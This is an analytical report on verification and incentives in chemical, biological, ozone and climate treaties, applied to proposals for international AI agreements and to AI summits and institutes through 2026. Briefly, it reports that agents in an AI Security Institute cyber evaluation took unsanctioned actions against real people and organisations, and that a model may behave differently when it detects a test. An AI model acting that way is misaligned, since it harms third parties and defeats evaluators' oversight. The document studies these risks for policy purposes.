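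### Protecting trade secrets

Chemical companies had good reason to dislike inspections, because a competitor that learned the temperature, catalyst and purity of a process might be able to copy it. But the American, European and Japanese industry associations decided to help design them, and from 1988 governments ran trial inspections at working plants to find out what inspectors needed to see.

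The resulting rules let inspectors check for weapons without learning much else. A plant's own staff take the samples and photographs inspectors request. Inspectors can analyse a sample on site with an instrument whose software compares it with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. The test can therefore show that sarin is absent without disclosing what the plant makes. During a challenge inspection, the host can cover equipment, shut down computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random. The host must then show in some other way that whatever it has hidden is not a weapon.

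The companies also had money at stake. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, and the American industry association warned that the United States could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if it did not join. The industry lobbied the Senate, which approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect. Few companies stood to lose any nerve-gas business, and the industry needed to repair its reputation after Western suppliers had helped Iraq build chemical weapons.

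### What the inspectors achieved and missed

Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, largely because destroying old nerve gas safely near American towns was slow and expensive. The OPCW verified the destruction of the entire declared stock.

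Inspectors could not verify what governments had not declared. In 2018, the year after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, two Russian agents used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury, according to the British government. Russia denies it. In 2017, assassins in Malaysia used the nerve agent VX to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader.

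Syria's violations were far larger. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed at least 1,144 people, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. Syria joined the treaty within weeks to avert American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which other countries removed and destroyed, but it hid part of its programme. An OPCW investigation found that in 2017 the Syrian air force attacked the village of Latamenah with sarin and chlorine, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Rights groups documented well over 200 chemical attacks during the war.

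The OPCW said repeatedly that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but its members were slow to act. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN team that had been identifying attackers. Russia could not veto a decision at the OPCW, whose treaty lets members decide by vote, and in 2018 they gave the OPCW the job instead. In 2020 its council gave Syria ninety days to declare what it had left out. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) reports that Syria took none of the required steps. In April 2021, nearly eight years after Ghouta, members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. President Assad, who was fighting to stay in power, had little reason to care about the suspension.

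Inspectors got much further after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites to them, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria regained its voting rights in July (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026), and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs. Russia still disputes findings against the old government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

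In Ukraine, the OPCW is limited partly by its legal powers. Its laboratories found CS, a type of tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected along the front. The treaty bans tear gas in war but allows police to use it, and the OPCW does not inspect police stocks. It also cannot start an investigation without a request from a member. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government blames Russia for using the gas. It wants the OPCW to identify those responsible.

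### Why only one ban has inspectors

Timing probably explains most of the difference. In 1972 the Soviet Union also rejected inspections for chemical weapons, so talks on those weapons continued. In 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it accepted challenge inspections in principle, and by 1993 the Cold War was over. The wait did harm, because in the meantime Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. But governments that had taken the quicker deal on biological weapons struggled to add inspections later. They had already agreed to give up the weapons, so they had little left to trade for inspections, and a single determined government could block the change.

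Chemical weapons are also easier to detect. An army needs tonnes of nerve gas, made from recognisable ingredients, and its traces can stay in soil for years. Germs occur in nature, and a state that cheats can destroy its stock and regrow it. Still, a biological weapons programme can sometimes be detected from its supplies. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. Iraq could not explain the difference and in 1995 admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors had powers that only a defeated country would accept, but they were able to expose the programme from its imports without having to find the germs themselves.

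Low military value helped both bans. Nixon thought he was giving up little when he renounced biological weapons in 1969. By the 1980s, modern armies had masks and suits against gas, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American chemical stockpile. But a weapon's value depends on who has it. Soviet planners wanted biological weapons for a war with the United States, and Assad used gas on people who had no masks.

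Industry support made inspection of private factories politically possible, but it would probably not have been enough without Gorbachev. Support from the drug companies alone probably could not have saved the biological protocol, given the American government's own objections.

There is evidence that verification does not decide whether a ban works. Syria used sarin after inspectors had come. The biological treaty has no inspections, yet CBW Events observes that biological weapons did not spread as many people had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The known exceptions include the Soviet programme and South Africa's small one in the 1980s. Other violations may have gone undetected, because nobody was looking very hard. In 1978, for example, most people would have counted the Soviet Union among the states that kept the treaty.

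Most governments probably obeyed the biological ban because they did not want the weapons, which are unreliable, widely hated and dangerous to the country that makes them. Inspecting these governments adds little. Inspectors also cannot stop a ruler who has decided to cheat and has a powerful protector. They can help most in a stag hunt, where each side would cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same. A few of Alibek's colleagues, for example, may have been willing to stop if they had known that the Americans had. Inspection did some good even in Syria, where it removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Assad could have used. Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin. No treaty can eliminate chlorine, because cities need it to clean their water.

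### AI laboratories and companies

Peaceful and military research can look the same in AI, as they can in biology. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at a small American drug company took their model for finding medicines and set it to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. An inspector watching the computers would have seen the usual program running on the same machines. A treaty that banned only harmful purposes would be as hard to verify for AI as it has been for biological weapons. An AI agreement would therefore also need limits on things that inspectors can observe, even though these would restrict some harmless work.

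In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast nuclear weapons, which need large infrastructure, with AI, which advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. That fits the drug company's experiment, but training a frontier model takes a data centre at least as conspicuous as a chemical plant. Governments could declare such sites, and inspectors could visit them. A small team that modifies an open-weight model is much more like a biology laboratory. In 2001, anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a single scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them. Inspecting states would probably not have stopped him, and an agreement about data centres would do equally little to stop a few people who already had a dangerous model.

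The chemical inspectors' methods are worth copying for inspecting the large companies. An inspector could run an agreed set of tests on a company's own computers and leave with only the results, so the model's weights would never leave the building. Checking how a company has used its chips is a separate problem. The tests are the weak point. Chemists agree on how to identify sarin, but Fujimoto and Benz note that AI has no comparable measurement that experts would all accept as proof. A model may also behave differently when it can detect a test.

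An agreement would limit AI companies' main product, but they might still accept inspections if they had to do so to buy advanced chips or sell in large markets. Fear of losing exports helped persuade chemical companies in a similar way. Governments could start trial inspections at willing companies before they agree on a treaty, as they did at chemical plants five years before the chemical weapons treaty was signed. The trials would show early which secrets an inspector needs to see.

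## Ozone and climate: why one agreement worked better

The gases that destroy ozone and those that warm the climate both spread around the planet, so every country benefits from other countries' cuts even if it makes none itself. This gives each country a reason to free-ride. Yet governments have almost ended the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, while carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are about two thirds higher than in 1990.

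### How the Montreal Protocol works

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they aren't flammable or toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light, and release chlorine that destroys it. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Two years later, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

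Under the first deal, rich countries would only halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, with better evidence, the members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Standing panels of scientists and engineers advise the members (the United Nations now has a scientific panel for AI too). The members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the treaty's list by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without new ratification, though in practice they have decided by consensus. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each member can reject.

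The treaty also bars members from trading CFCs with non-members. Members agreed to stop importing products from non-members that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could make as many CFCs as it liked, but the market for them would shrink every time another country joined.

Since 1991, a fund paid for by richer members of the Montreal Protocol has covered the extra costs that developing countries face in switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India refused to sign the protocol in 1987, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members agreed to create the fund.

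The fund is now under financial pressure. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The previous three-year sum was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The United States had argued a year earlier that this was too much and that the fund would probably not approve much more than half of it, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The $335 million carried over suggests that the American argument had some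 basis in unspent money, but not that developing countries need less.

When a member misses a target, a committee usually starts by asking for a plan and offering help. Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline, so other countries helped pay to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. Members adopted nine decisions under this procedure at their 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). They can suspend a country's rights under the treaty but rarely need to, since most countries that fall behind lack money or administrators.

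### What the air samples showed

All 198 possible parties have joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) gives the dates by which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expected ozone to return to its 1980 level, taken from an assessment published in 2022: about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (ABC Audio, 2026) puts the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s.

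The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and reports that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying gas as it did in 2000.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, and no inspectors visit their factories to check. But CFCs that escape mix into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. By 2012, countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, so its concentration should have been falling steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the fall had since slowed by about half. The best explanation was that somebody was emitting roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year.

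That summer EIA investigators reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam, because it was cheap. In 2019 another team traced about half of the global increase to eastern China, using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan that happened to be downwind. China disputed the scale of the problem but inspected foam makers and shut down illegal producers. By the end of 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

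The treaty's members could not have found the source so quickly if the factories had been in India or central Africa, where there are few suitable monitoring stations. Emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant, are well above what countries report, and the gap is similarly unexplained. In November 2026 members responded by encouraging each other to share data voluntarily, but they could not agree on arrangements for new stations. The WMO has warned that the ability to track ozone's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

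### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 copied Montreal's idea of binding targets. Developed countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind. President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify Kyoto, and President Bush rejected the treaty in 2001.

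Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below 1990 levels. Its emissions were well above 1990 levels when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave. The government said that staying would mean spending about $14 billion on emission credits from other countries. The protocol required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but no country had to accept a target for that period, and any country could withdraw.

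The countries that stayed in the treaty met their targets as a group. The collapse of industry in eastern Europe after 1990 helped, because it had cut emissions before the treaty existed. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries with no target.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each country writes for itself and updates every five years. Each country reports on its progress, and other countries review the reports. There is no penalty for missing a pledge. Almost every country joined, which is easier when members choose their own obligations.

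By November 2026, 167 members of the Paris Agreement had submitted new pledges and 140 had filed their first progress reports, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that month's UN climate conference in Turkey. The draft credits the agreement with "significant collective progress", because some projections before 2015 had warming above 4°C and current plans, if fully carried out, would mean about 2.6°C. The agreement's aim is to stay well below 2°C, and countries may not carry out their plans. It is also hard to know how much of the difference is due to the agreement, since solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same years. The conference never adopted the proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected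 it in the final hours, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) recounts.

The United States, the second-largest emitter, left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. President Trump also ordered the country to leave the UN climate convention under which the agreement was adopted. Global emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025.

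### Why climate treaties stay small or weak

In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries an environmental treaty could hold if nobody could force them to join or stay. Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Each cut costs the country making it 7 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 3 each. A country acting alone would lose 4, so it does nothing. If all ten act, each gains 30 − 7 = 23.

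Countries can sign a treaty, and its members then do whatever is best for them as a group. Two members would not act, because acting would bring each of them 6 − 7 = −1, but three would, because it would bring each of them 9 − 7 = 2.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 23 | none outside | 27 |

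A treaty with three members is stable. If one leaves, the other two stop cutting, so the country that left gets 0 instead of 2. An outsider has no reason to join, because it already gets 9 and would get 5 as a fourth member. Any larger treaty loses members, because the others keep cutting when one leaves. The country that leaves saves 7 and loses only the 3 it got from its own cut, so it gains 4. Canada's exit from Kyoto was much like this, since the other members did not raise their emissions in response.

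The stable treaty has three members whether there are ten countries or a hundred, because this reasoning doesn't depend on the number of countries. But the missing members matter much more when there are a hundred. With ten countries, the treaty achieves 69 of a possible 230, or 30%, while with a hundred it achieves 879 of a possible 29,300, or 3%.

The model wrongly assumes that countries are identical and that a treaty is a single decision. In a repeated game, countries could threaten to stop cutting if anyone left. Barrett replies that carrying out the threat would hurt the countries that made it, and that they would be tempted to renegotiate. The model also leaves out the option that governments chose in Paris. A treaty that requires only what countries would have done anyway can include every country and achieve very little.

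### Making it costly to stay out

Trade limits can remove the incentive to leave a treaty. Suppose each of the ten countries also gets 1 from trading with each of the others, and treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders. If all ten have joined, a country gets 32 by staying (23 plus 9 from trade) and 27 by leaving, so it stays.

Getting all ten countries to join is harder. With three members, an outsider that joined would gain 3 in trade with them but lose 6 in trade with the other outsiders, and making its own cut would leave it another 4 worse off. Joining is worthwhile only once seven other countries are in, and after that every remaining country wants to join. A treaty can overcome this by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the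 chemicals.

Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. If nine countries join and one stays out, the outsider loses trade with nine countries, while each member loses trade with only one. If five join and five stay out, each member loses as much trade as each outsider, and members might quietly go on trading with outsiders.

Payments are another incentive. In the treaty of three, a fourth country would lose 4 by cutting, because the cut costs it 7 and it gets back 3. Its cut is worth 9 to the three members together. They could pay it 5, which would leave them 4 better off together and the fourth country 1 better off. This is roughly what the Montreal fund does for developing countries. But each donor would prefer the others to pay, so the fund can have its own free-rider problem.

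### Why Montreal worked

The Montreal Protocol had clever rules, but it also addressed an easier problem than climate change. Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could therefore control the chemicals by limiting a few dozen factories instead of millions of refrigerator owners. This helps to explain why the treaty was simple to run, but not why the companies, which had fought regulation for years, stopped opposing it.

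Substitutes explain more of the difference. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s and said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Once the phase-out was certain, electronics firms found that they could clean many circuit boards with soapy water or skip cleaning them. So the substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. But the companies had good reason to think they could find some, and the large chemical companies expected to sell them at a higher price, neither of which was true of substitutes for coal and oil in 1997.

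American self-interest was also unusually strong. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion, so in Barrett's terms it had no free-rider problem to solve. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated American costs of about $325 billion and benefits of about $12 billion. Later research puts climate damage much higher, but American politicians had figures like these at the time.

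China and India probably joined because of the fund and the trade limits. Both expected their CFC use to grow with their economies, so none of the above explains why they joined.

A later amendment to the Montreal Protocol helps show whether the treaty succeeded because of its design or its circumstances. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are harmless to ozone but warm the climate. In 2016 members meeting in Kigali agreed to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% over the following decades, with slower schedules for developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the 198 members have ratified it, almost all have met their first targets, and world production and consumption fell in 2024. The protocol's methods can therefore work on a climate problem. According to the Secretariat, limits on production suited HFCs better than the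 UN climate treaties' approach of controlling emissions, because substitutes existed for many uses.

President Trump signed the American legislation on HFCs in his first term, though he has twice taken his country out of the Paris Agreement. American companies made the replacements for HFCs. Durwood Zaelke, a campaigner quoted in Bartels's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*, says Trump signed at the request of industry groups.

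Affordable substitutes were probably the most important of these causes, since they kept the cost of joining low and turned the producers into allies. Good design then brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed out. The same rules probably would not have rescued Kyoto. Few products contained CFCs, so banning trade in them cost members little, but nearly everything takes fossil fuel to make, and cutting off trade with the United States would have hurt members badly. In 2026 the European Union began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods, which is a milder and therefore more believable measure than a trade ban.

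### Which of them AI resembles

The supply of AI chips looks even more concentrated than the supply of CFCs was. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are each harder to replace than DuPont was. A group of countries that controlled these firms could sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted safety rules, much like Montreal's trade limits. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips for as long as nobody else could make comparable ones.

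The United States can't threaten China with the loss of chips that its export controls already block, though it could offer to sell China more as a reward for joining an AI agreement. This carries a risk that the CFC trade did not, because a country could join, buy a million chips, then leave and keep using them for years, whereas a country expelled from the ozone treaty would soon have needed more CFCs. The chip companies also have less reason to help than DuPont had, since a slowdown would reduce their sales without giving them a substitute to sell.

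Demand for AI is more like demand for fossil fuels than demand for CFCs, and it may be even harder to limit. CFCs were useful, but nobody thought the country with the most of them would dominate the others. In the ten-country example, trade limits kept everyone in because staying was worth 32 and leaving was worth 27. If being the only country still racing ahead were worth another 10, leaving would be worth 37. The members would then need a threat more than one and a half times as large to keep everyone in. The gain from racing ahead is greatest when every other country is holding back, so each country that joins may make staying out more attractive.

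Barrett's model is less discouraging for AI than for the climate because fewer countries need to cooperate. Three countries can do little about carbon dioxide, but only the United States and China now have several companies near the AI frontier. If each country's caution were worth 4 to both, instead of 3, joint caution would bring each 8 − 7 = 1, and neither could leave without ending the agreement and losing that 1. A third country that caught up would get 8 by staying out and 5 by joining, so the first two would need to offer it chips, money or access to their AI models to bring it in. Doing so would be more urgent than in Barrett's model, where an outsider fails to help but can't undo the members' restraint.

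There is no good substitute for the most capable AI either. People could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators, but a company that stops training larger models gives up whatever those models could have done. Its customers may not be satisfied with narrower systems, although one that predicts the shapes of proteins is already useful for medicine. The best hope for a real substitute is a method of building AI that is equally capable and much safer. The history of the Montreal Protocol gives some reason to set limits before such a method exists, since DuPont searched seriously for CFC substitutes only when it expected regulation. But regulation can't guarantee that such a method can be found, and a replacement can solve one problem and create another, as HFCs did.

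Outsiders would also find it harder to detect cheating on an AI agreement. CFC-11 emissions were detectable because the gas mixed into air that could be sampled in South Korea and Japan. Satellite images can show a large data centre and help estimate its power use, but they can't show whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Parts of the Montreal Protocol's design would still be worth copying, especially the power to tighten limits without negotiating a new treaty. Members would have to lower a limit on computing power often as algorithms improve, and they would fall behind if every member had to ratify each change.

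Exemptions would need the same regular review. The Montreal negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Instead, the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are about 3.6% of production and could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by six to eleven years. Members discussed the exemption in 2025 but could not agree on what to do. AI companies would probably ask for a similar exemption for models they use only internally, and it would look harmless at first for much the same reasons.

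## AI summits and United Nations bodies, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have met mainly to discuss the dangers of AI and to set up bodies that study them. They have no binding international limits on AI to adjust, whereas the members of the Montreal Protocol meet every year to adjust limits that already bind them.

### Four summits

| Summit | Who backed the main text | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|
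| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | None |

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. He recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". That November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both the United States and China signed its declaration. *The AI Safety Summit*, by Mewies and Jackson, lists among the event's main messages that AI could do catastrophic harm whether or not anyone intends it, and that countries need to work together because the risks cross borders.

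The signatories promised no limits, but Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test AI models, and the governments backed a scientific report on the risks. A smaller group of governments and companies, without China, agreed that governments should help test the most powerful models before release.

At Seoul, ministers promised something more specific. They would work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them, and have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not sign. (Sixteen companies made their own safety commitments there, and these turned out to matter more than the ministers' text.)

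The thresholds never appeared. France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that many attendees described the summit as closer to a trade show than a forum for managing AI. China and India signed the final statement, which called for AI to be open, inclusive and safe.

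The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security. It would have been hard to address either objection without making the other worse.

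India's AI Impact Summit concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still support the declaration because the main initiatives in it are voluntary.

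The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how much governments have agreed to do, as it was for the Paris climate agreement. The subject changed at the G7 too. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the group's leaders mostly wrote about growth and competitiveness that June, two years after the G7 had started work on a code of conduct for AI companies. They suggest that faster progress in AI made governments keener to compete for the gains.

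Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so a summit about restraint gave their governments little to do. India's agenda gave them a reason to attend, so the change was not only a retreat. But it moved the discussion away from the few countries whose decisions could cause or prevent a catastrophe.

### Testing models together

The safety institutes have outlasted the summit's original agenda. Their researchers test, for instance, whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. They usually need the developer's cooperation, at least for unreleased models, and they have no power of their own to stop a release.

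The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. They published results on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. On a set of American cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the other models in the comparison. The institutes tested o1 before its release but published their findings 13 days after the release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its cyber abilities were behind those of the leading closed American models.

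A wider network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. China was not a founding member. The network's early exercises focused more on how to test models than on whether a particular model was safe. In one, institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that the safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Another, published in July 2025, examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks involving AI agents. The network last met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, the British member.

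An agreement would depend on this work, because AI inspectors still have no standard test like the one for sarin. If American and Japanese testers get different results from the same model, neither government has good reason to accept the other's word that a developer has complied. The network's results so far are a start on that problem, but because China is not a founding member, they do not yet address it between the United States and China, where it matters most.

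Testing also carries risks. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that its AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. A government laboratory can lose control of a model too, so an international testing body would need rules for its own experiments.

### New names and unequal budgets

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute would study the most serious risks, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that undermines human control. Its scientists would not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. The change was smaller than the new name suggested, since the institute would still study loss of control.

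In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included helping companies write voluntary standards, looking for hidden flaws in foreign models and guarding against overregulation by other governments, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The international network of such institutes has also been renamed, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

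Funding is a better guide to governments' priorities than the names of their testing institutes. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets. The United States therefore spends far less on its centre than Britain does, even though it has most of the leading AI developers and Britain has only one. Other American agencies also work on AI security. The British government's November 2026 budget added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier models and protecting hospitals and schools from cyberattacks.

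The American centre still has influence. It takes part in the government's testing of frontier models before release, and in October 2026 the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to the president's staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Chesterman notes that the testing is voluntary and its benchmarks are classified. The testing may give Washington a good idea of what American models can do, but it gives other governments almost no assurance.

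### A shared account of the science

The report that governments backed at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, a first full edition before Paris and a second before New Delhi. The report summarises research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well precautions work, but does not recommend policies.

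An advisory panel comments on the drafts. The second edition (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists over 30 countries and organisations that nominated panel members. The list includes China, India and the European Union but not the United States, which had nominated someone for the first edition. American scientists can still contribute, but their government can now more easily say that the findings are other people's.

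Shared facts could help with coordination even without a signed agreement. A government that would hold back if its rival did too needs to believe that the rival also sees the risk. A report that both governments helped to review is evidence of that. However, the report doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, because the experts disagree too much.

Scientists also meet outside this process. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the results of a conference that researchers held in Singapore in May 2026. The steering committee included people from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, all acting in a personal capacity, so they could not commit their governments to anything. But the US and Chinese governments would probably ask people like them to design inspections, and it would help if they already knew each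 other.

### The United Nations

The summits at first left out most of the world. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body reviewed seven leading initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. Chesterman recounts that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, while at least a hundred states belonged to none. That September UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact and agreed in it to set up two bodies within the UN.

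The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country, who serve for three years as individuals rather than delegates. They are to write a yearly summary of the evidence that informs policy without prescribing it. Their mandate excludes military AI, and therefore some of the most dangerous uses. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

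The UN panel's work overlaps heavily with the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel has more legitimacy because nearly every state had a vote on it, but work on the report began more than two years earlier. If the two disagree, a government can cite whichever it prefers.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting open to all UN members, with companies and researchers taking part. Its founding resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs summarise the discussion, but the summary is not binding. Chesterman recalls that when states discussed UN institutions for AI in 2024, they had "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

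He also points to a difference in the wording of the Global Digital Compact. States commit to making their digital laws consistent with human rights, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect those rights. The UN could hardly have done more because it has no direct authority over companies, though its member states do have that authority within their own borders.

In late September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated Press reported that they warned of a risk to everyone. Days earlier, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had proposed that the United States lead the development of common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the company also wanted these standards to cover self-improving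 AI.

A briefing creates no obligations. Security Council decisions bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. The companies also have an interest in rules written by their own government. That doesn't make the warnings insincere, since a company that fears its rivals' carelessness would want common rules too.

### A binding treaty that leaves out most frontier risks

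One agreement from these years, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is legally binding on countries that ratify it. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and countries outside Europe such as Canada and Japan followed. At least five countries must ratify the convention before it takes effect, and fewer than five had done so by the end of 2025.

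A country that ratifies the treaty must make sure that its public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It must also assess risks, give people a way to challenge decisions that affect them, and report to a conference of members. These requirements could protect someone wrongly accused of benefit fraud because of a faulty algorithm.

The convention would do little about a dangerous frontier model. Each country can choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies in other ways. National defence falls outside the convention, members need not apply it to national security, and most research and development is exempt until the system is in use. The conference can discuss a member's failings but cannot impose penalties. These gaps cover most of the activity that worries people about an AI race,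 but negotiators probably had to accept them to get so many governments to sign.

### The G20 and the Carolina Principles

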